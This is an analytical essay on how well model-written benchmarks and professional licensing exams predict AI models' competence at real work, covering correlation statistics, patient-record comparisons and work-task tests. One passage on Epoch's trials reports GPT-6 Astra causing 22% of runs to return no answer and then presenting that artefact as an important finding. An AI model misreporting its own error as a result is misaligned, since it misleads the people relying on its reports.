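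Two experiments come closer to a comparison with real exams. In the first, Majurski and Matuszek compared their textbook questions in six subjects with the matching parts of MMLU-Pro, which contains some college exam problems. The rank correlation was 0.83 and the accuracy correlation was 0.78.

*YourBench* (2025) used Wikipedia pages to recreate seven subjects from MMLU, including anatomy and astronomy, for less than $2 each. Eight models took both versions, and their average scores put them in the same order on each, a rank correlation of 1.00. Across all 56 separate scores, one for each model in each subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30. The new anatomy questions may have been unusually hard and the new astronomy questions unusually easy, which would lower this correlation even if both versions ranked the models the same way within each subject. Either way, the new test could not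 reliably show which subjects a model was weak in.

Neither experiment used a complete licensing exam, and MMLU has no pass mark and no statistics from candidates.

### Whether generated questions are easier

*YourBench* reports that models scored lower on its questions than on MMLU's, and presents this as a sign that the new questions were more challenging. But models may have memorised some of MMLU, and some of the new questions may have been faulty. When annotators checked 2,000 questions that YourBench had generated from other documents, they found about 85% valid. If a model gets 90% of valid questions right and guesses among four options on the faulty ones, it scores 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 25% ≈ 80%, so faulty questions alone could make a test look ten points harder.

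Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, removed faulty questions more carefully and found the opposite. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests: CondaQA, on negation, and DROP, on quantities. They kept a question only if one of the researchers judged it valid and at least two of three people agreed on its answer. In the table, CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers, while DROP scores also include partial credit.

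| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |

Every model scored higher on the model-written questions, though the difference was very small for Llama on CondaQA. The quality ratings of sixteen language-processing researchers would not have predicted this. Without knowing which questions a model had written, they called 65% of the model-written CondaQA questions valid and 58% of the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that the model followed the instructions closely and wrote simple questions, while people interpreted the instructions more freely and wrote harder ones. The prompts given to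 the model also split the writing into small steps, which may have made the questions even easier.

The size of the difference on DROP is partly due to sampling. On a larger set of human-written DROP questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9. Against those scores, the model-written version was easier by seven points instead of 17 for o3-mini, and by four instead of 24 for Llama.

The five models ranked in the same order on both versions of DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last to first, and the rank correlation works out to −0.3. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. That is a strong conclusion to draw from five models and a small test. The CondaQA percentages imply about 116 human-written questions, so each score has a margin of error of about eight points, and luck could account for much of the reordering.

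GPT-4 Turbo gained little from having written the questions. Measured against the other four models, its self-bias was −0.06 on CondaQA and 0.03 on DROP. People had supplied the answers, so it could not benefit from its own mistakes in the answer key.

### What a high correlation proves

The correlation between two tests depends heavily on which models take them. If one model truly gets 70% of such questions right and another 80%, a test of 800 questions will almost never rank them in the wrong order. But if the two models are at 94% and 95%, the worse one will score higher about one time in five.

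The standard error of a score of 94% on 800 questions is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 800) = 0.0084

or about 0.8 percentage points. Strong models already score this high on real exams. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored at least 94% in every part of Brazil's 2024 ENEM exam. Each part of the ENEM has only 45 questions, so the standard error there is about 3.5 points.

Even two perfect tests of the same ability would not agree perfectly, because each uses a limited sample of questions. Their expected correlation is

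variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of sampling error)

Suppose a group of models averages 60% and their true scores have a standard deviation of ten points. With 800 questions per test, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the expected correlation between two tests is 100 / (100 + 3) = 0.97. If the group averages 94% with a standard deviation of one point, the expected correlation falls to 1 / (1 + 0.7) = 0.59, even though the tests are equally good. Published correlations mostly come from groups with widely spread scores, like the first. The 13 models that Majurski and Matuszek tested ranged from one with three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to one with 235 billion or more. A correlation of 0.91 for such a group is little evidence of whether a generated test could separate the best two.

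A high correlation also doesn't show that two tests measure the same thing, because capable models tend to do better on almost any test. Majurski and Matuszek gave models one test on a survey of contaminated benchmarks and another on the US government's AI Action Plan. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both, again with a correlation of 0.91. The subjects have little in common, and the models often had to guess because both documents were newer than their training data.

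Human-written tests do not agree perfectly with each other either, so the agreement among them is a fairer standard of comparison than perfect agreement. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, compared the results of 52 models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Among five exam-style tests, including MMLU, C-Eval and AGIEval, every pair had a rank correlation above 0.7. GAOKAO-Bench, which takes its questions from China's college entrance exam, agreed less well with the others. Two human-written tests of common sense, PIQA and SIQA, had a correlation of only 0.06.

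By this standard, the correlation of 0.83 between textbook questions and MMLU-Pro is respectable. But Zan and colleagues' models were closer in size, which makes high correlations less likely. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 is also wide, from roughly 0.5 to 0.95.

Finally, correlations do not measure how high the scores are. The two versions of DROP ranked the models identically, but scores on one were 17 to 24 points higher, so the same pass mark would be easier to reach on that version. Even a generated test that ranks models well cannot show whether a model would pass a real exam unless someone first establishes how scores on the two correspond.

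### GPT-4 on two psychology tests

Scores can differ widely between tests of the same subject. GPT-4 scored 84% on ConceptPsy, whose questions it had written, and 67% on CPsyExam, which uses official and mock exam questions. This gap alone doesn't show that GPT-4 wrote itself an easy test or that human examiners ask harder questions.

Much of the gap comes from the answer format. Every ConceptPsy question has one right answer, while a quarter of the CPsyExam questions in the 67% average can have several, and a model must pick all of them to score. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 79% on knowledge questions with one right answer and 44% on those with several. On case studies, it scored 64% and 40%. Leaving out the questions with several answers raises its average from 67% to 76%, and leaving out the case studies as well raises it to 79%, only five points below its ConceptPsy score.

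Comparing GPT-4 with other models suggests that self-bias doesn't explain most of the remaining difference. It could if it were as large as the average that Yuan and colleagues found in language understanding, which would be about four points on ConceptPsy. The table shows models that appear in both papers.

| Model | ConceptPsy | CPsyExam, knowledge questions with one answer | CPsyExam, overall |
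|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 62% | 51% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 65% | 54% | 43% |
| Yi-34B | 85% | 34% | 28% |

With GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM2-6B as the reference group, GPT-4's ratio is 1.20 on ConceptPsy and 1.36 on the single-answer knowledge questions in CPsyExam. By this measure its self-bias is −0.16, meaning that GPT-4 had a bigger lead on the human-written questions than on the ones it wrote. Two reference models are too few for a reliable estimate, and GPT-4 may have seen some of the exam questions in training. But the result fits the theory that wrong answer keys cause most self-bias, because psychologists had checked ConceptPsy's questions and corrected many of the faults.

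Yi-34B had the strangest results. It beat GPT-4 on the test GPT-4 had written but scored not far above chance on the exam questions. It is unlikely to have known 85% of one psychology syllabus and almost none of another. Zhang and colleagues tested the chat version, while Zhao and colleagues list the model only as "YI-34B" and may have used a version that wasn't trained to follow instructions, which could have failed to give its answers in the required form. The difference between the two published scores probably comes from how the researchers ran the model rather than from the questions.

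## What exam scores say about professional work

Neither a generated test nor a licensing exam would show that a model could do the job, even if every model scored the same on both. A pass is good evidence about a person partly because of the training and screening that came before it. Candidates for a medical licence have spent years in medical school and seen patients under supervision, and their teachers could have stopped them from continuing. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the exam as a check of the baseline knowledge a doctor needs before starting to practise.

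Invented numbers can illustrate how much this background matters. Suppose 90% of the people who sit an exam are competent, and 95% of competent candidates and 40% of the others pass. Then 96% of those who pass are competent (0.855/(0.855 + 0.04)). Now suppose a hospital thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being competent at a job. A competent model would pass 95% of the time, but an incompetent one would pass 80% of the time, because it can know the facts without being able to do the rest of the job. A pass then raises the hospital's estimate from 30% to only 34% (0.285/(0.285 + 0.56)).

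### From a score to competence

Inferring from an exam score that a person can do a job takes several steps, and only some of the reasons that justify those steps for a person also apply to a language model.

| Step | Grounds for a person | Grounds for a model |
|---|---|---|
| From right answers to knowledge of the subject | The exam follows a blueprint and its questions are new to the candidate | The same, if the benchmark kept the blueprint and the questions are new to the model |
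| From knowledge to handling a real case | The same training taught both, with supervised practice | None from the exam |
| From single cases to a whole job | Ordinary abilities, such as remembering last week's patient or asking a colleague for help | Depends on the software the model works through |
| From this year's work to next year's | The licence holder is still the same person | The developer may have replaced the model |

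When recent models score high on new exam papers, we can fairly safely infer that they have the knowledge being tested. Real cases are harder than exam questions, partly for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave when they doubted that GPT-4 had the reasoning people use at work. They are also harder because exam questions supply information that a professional would have to gather. The question about heart failure, for example, states that the patient wakes at night and has to sit up to breathe, which a doctor would have to find out by asking.

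*MentalHospital* (2026) tests this part of the work by comparing 12 models with eight experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored an average of 27 points more than Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the models specialised in medicine, and the experts scored 37 points more. These gaps may overstate the difference, since Baichuan-M2 isn't necessarily the strongest of the 12. In ratings of quality, the best models did better than the experts on expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22), diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and choice of treatment (3.48 against 2.96), but the experts were better interviewers (4.25 against 3.72). So the models were weaker at getting information from a patient than at judging it afterwards, and exams mostly test the judging.

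People who use a model may also leave out important details or fail to follow good advice. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives the right advice in 95% of fully described cases, and that members of the public mention everything that matters 60% of the time and follow good advice 80% of the time. The model then leads them to the right action in only 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 46%, of cases. A model that scored better on exams could improve only the first of these numbers, which is already close to its maximum. A hospital or company that plans to offer a model to the public should therefore test it with members of the public.

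### Comparing exam questions with patient records

Alaa and colleagues reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams, while the other 40% used hospital data. They accept that exam bodies have refined these exams over decades by observing people, but see no compelling reason to assume the exams serve the same purpose for models.

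They want benchmark makers to state what a benchmark measures and then give evidence that it does, as psychologists do for their tests. Their example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. Psychologists have compared its scores with clinical diagnoses to test its criterion validity (whether scores predict something outside the test). They have also compared its questions with the official symptoms of depression to test its content validity (whether it covers the subject). One check of its content found that it captured six of the nine official criteria well and missed agitation completely.

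Alaa and colleagues then tried similar checks on MedQA, using records from a large academic medical centre. For each question, they looked for ten doctors' notes that named the correct answer (a drug or a diagnosis) in the section on assessment and treatment. They tested each model on both the questions and the matching patients. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and does not appear in their paper.

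| Model | MedQA questions | Patient cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

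Every model scored lower on the real patient cases than on the questions. The paper calls the correlation between the two sets of scores modest, but the rank correlation across these seven models is −0.04, which is close to zero. Llama 3 came sixth on the questions and first on the patient cases. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the patient cases, which may explain its low score there, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to about 0.1. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7, so a strong relationship is still possible.

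A right answer on a question was a better guide to the same model's success with matching patients. Alaa and colleagues conclude otherwise, because the accuracy in the fourth column is not much higher than the accuracy in the third. But the third column already includes the cases in the fourth. It is more informative to compare them with the cases matched to questions the model got wrong. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, has an overall accuracy of r on the patients, and an accuracy of α on patients matched to its right answers, its accuracy on the others is

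(r − pα) / (1 − p)

For PMY MedLlama, this is (0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45)/0.25 = 0.09, far below 0.45. The difference is at least 17 points for five of the seven models. (The calculation assumes that every question had the same number of patients.) Part of this difference probably arises because some diagnoses are easy in any setting. MedQA results therefore helped somewhat to predict which cases a model would handle well, but not which model would handle cases best.

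The drop in accuracy has several possible causes. Real notes contain many more medical concepts than MedQA's patient descriptions, and much of the detail is irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The patient cases had no answer options, so models could not gain from guessing. Correcting for blind guessing among four options would reduce Llama 3's MedQA score from 54% to 39%, which is lower than its score on the patients. The matching was also crude, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge, since two patients who need the same drug may have little else in common.

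The experiment is more useful as a demonstration of a method than as evidence about licensing exams, because most of MedQA's American questions seem to come from commercial websites and the models are now old. A hospital could repeat it with newer models and real exam questions. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only the results, so they would not have to share patients' data.

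### Tests made from work tasks

Other researchers test models on pieces of professional work instead of exam questions. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. More than 250 experts helped develop the test, which has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, although 323 were still awaiting final checks. Moving a running cheetah from one video into a video of a race is an acceptable task, but applying a colour filter would be too small.

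The test is for agents, which are language models that use a computer through software called a harness. Programs score most of the results by comparing them with an expert's. Some errors reduce the score to zero. For example, an agent gets no credit for a cutting machine path that would cause a collision, however precise the rest of the path is. On an exam, a dangerous answer usually loses no more marks than a trivial mistake.

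The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed perfectly. Codex is OpenAI's harness, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and OpenClaw can run models from many companies.

| Agent | Easiest tasks (67) | One or more from every field (55) | Hardest tasks (38) | All 152 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
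| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 26.9% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 15.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 13.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The hardest group consists of tasks that most agents fail, which makes the zeros less surprising. The agents also got much of the work right without completing it. Codex with GPT-5.5, for example, earned an average of 65% of the available credit on the easiest tasks. With 152 tasks, its overall result has a margin of error of about seven points, so the test can't distinguish between the top three agents in the table.

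GPT-5.4 did almost three times as well in OpenClaw as in Codex. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model usually matters about three times as much as the choice of harness, the software that runs the model, but this example shows that results on work tasks depend on both. An exam score doesn't measure the effect of the harness, and an employer would have to choose one.

Claude Code with Opus 4.7 misunderstood the task or chose the wrong approach in about three-quarters of its failures. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a lack of knowledge about the field. Models that do very well on exams can still lack this knowledge because work requires a different kind. An architect knows, for example, which program colleagues would use to turn a drawing into a three-dimensional model, but few exams test this.

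#### Which work to test

Sun and colleagues chose their fields from the US government's classification of occupations and left out work that is not mainly digital, so much of what nurses and dentists do is missing. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields this way. They argue that AI affects the economy very unevenly, so people who want to follow the best models should test the work where those models matter most. Their own test has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design and finance, and they deliberately left out government and real estate.

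Choosing which work to test is like drawing up the blueprint for a licensing exam. A test of the most valuable work suits an investor, while someone who wants to know how many jobs a model could do needs a broader sample. For a single profession, a narrower test may be better than either. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 160 tasks each for investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Professionals in those fields wrote the tasks and estimated that each takes an experienced person one to two hours on average.

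Work tests can also miss the main purpose of a licence, which is to protect the public. *ShellBench* (2026) reviews seven tests of professional work and finds that only one has a safety component.

#### Epoch's test of its own jobs

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its employees' work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The 11 tasks included designing graphics and planning research. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, its own Google account and one attempt at each task.

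In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. They still count this as a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. Someone who knew all the statistics in a textbook could still make this mistake.

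Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first attempt. This makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but the average therefore leaves out work that models can already do.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

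#### Do these results follow exam results?

Exam scores do not predict a model's level of performance on work tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 708 out of 750 in the newspaper trial of China's 2026 university entrance exam but completed 15.8% of the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*. Scores on other tests with practical tasks do not predict this level either. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through text commands, but 23.3% on the 105 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* that run on Linux.

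The order of models is a fairer comparison. When Sun and colleagues ran models from several companies in OpenClaw, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6, which beat the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Exams would probably produce a similar order, since newer and larger models tend to do better on them too. The order is less predictable among close rivals. On the Thai bar exam essays, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 marks and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 completed 20.5% of the work tasks, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 14.1%. This is weak evidence, because the bar exam had only three questions and used a different version of GPT-5.4. A proper test would need to give a large group of similar models both a licensing exam and tasks from the same profession.

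### Do tests of the same ability agree?

If exams measured distinct abilities in models, scores on two tests of medical or general knowledge should agree more with each other than with scores on a test of reasoning. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by giving 56 benchmarks to 53 models. They excluded eight benchmarks because the top models' scores were too close together or depended on whether models followed the answer format. They grouped the remaining 48 by what each was supposed to measure, with MedQA and MMLU under knowledge and questions from the American law school admission test under reasoning.

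Knowledge tests mostly agreed with other knowledge tests, and reasoning tests with other reasoning tests, but both often agreed just as well with tests of the other kind.

Desai and colleagues confirmed this using the answers to individual questions. They took two benchmarks at a time, hid a fifth of the answers, and used a simple version of item response theory to predict which hidden answers were right. They did this once with a single ability for each model across both benchmarks, and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by the chance that the predictions rank a right answer above a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

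| Pair of benchmarks | Average improvement from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| One on refusing harmful requests, one on not refusing harmless ones | 0.062 |

Separating knowledge from reasoning helped less than separating two tests of reasoning. The last row shows that the method can detect a large difference. A high MedQA score may therefore reflect a model's general capability more than its command of medicine.

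The choice of models probably contributed to this result. They ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability. Knowledge and reasoning might be easier to tell apart among models of similar strength.

They also found that, across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. But all the tests in this comparison that used a model as the marker were about refusal, so the effects of format and subject are hard to separate.

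### What exams can still reveal

A failed exam can be more informative than a pass. In the invented hospital example, a fail would lower the estimated probability that the model is competent from 30% to 0.015/(0.015 + 0.14), or about 10%, while a pass would raise it by only four points. The results from patient records are consistent with this, since PMY MedLlama was right about only 9% of the patients matched to questions it got wrong. But a model can also fail because it puts its answers in the wrong form, as Llama 4 Scout did in Korea, so testers should rule this out before drawing conclusions from a fail.

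Results for separate subjects can show where a model is weak, even when its average is high. The Korean pharmacists' exam showed that o3-mini had a poor knowledge of drug law. It also tested rules that apply only in Korea, which a translated American exam would have left out. The work tests similarly leave out other countries' rules when their tasks come from one country. A national exam is often the only large set of questions on local law and practice that experts have already written and checked.

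Exams are also much cheaper to run than tests of professional work. A single attempt at one task in *Agents' Last Exam* typically costs $3 to $10 and takes between tens of minutes and several hours. Running Claude Code with Fable 5 on all three groups of tasks cost about $2,400. A developer could use exams to rule out unsuitable models and run the expensive tests only on the rest.

### The same evidence for model-written questions

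Model-written questions also need evidence from outside the test. Most of the evidence for them so far is that they rank models in much the same order as human-written questions do. But no one has shown that the human-written questions predict performance at work, so similar rankings don't show that the model-written ones do.

Even then, the evidence would not carry over automatically. If a generated test has a correlation of a with an exam, and the exam has a correlation of b with performance at work, the generated test's correlation with performance at work must lie in the range

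ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Majurski and Matuszek found a correlation of 0.83 between scores on their textbook questions and scores on MMLU-Pro. If MMLU-Pro scores had a correlation of 0.5 with performance at work, a figure chosen for illustration, the textbook questions' correlation with performance at work could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.90 (0.415 ± 0.483). The textbook questions could therefore predict performance at work better than MMLU-Pro does, or fail to predict it.

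Desai and colleagues' results give another reason to check what a test measures. Language models wrote two of the three tests in their unsafe-behaviour group, one on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one on risks from advanced AI. The third test asks about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. On average, the three agreed more closely with tests of capability than with one another, so at least some of them may not measure what their names suggest. The dangerous-knowledge test could account for much of this pattern, since more capable models know more.

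The comparison with patient records would work equally well for model-written questions. A hospital could have a model write questions from its own treatment guidelines, match each question to past patients, and see whether models that answer correctly also make the right decisions about those patients. It could also include exam questions on the same conditions to find out which set better predicts the models' decisions.
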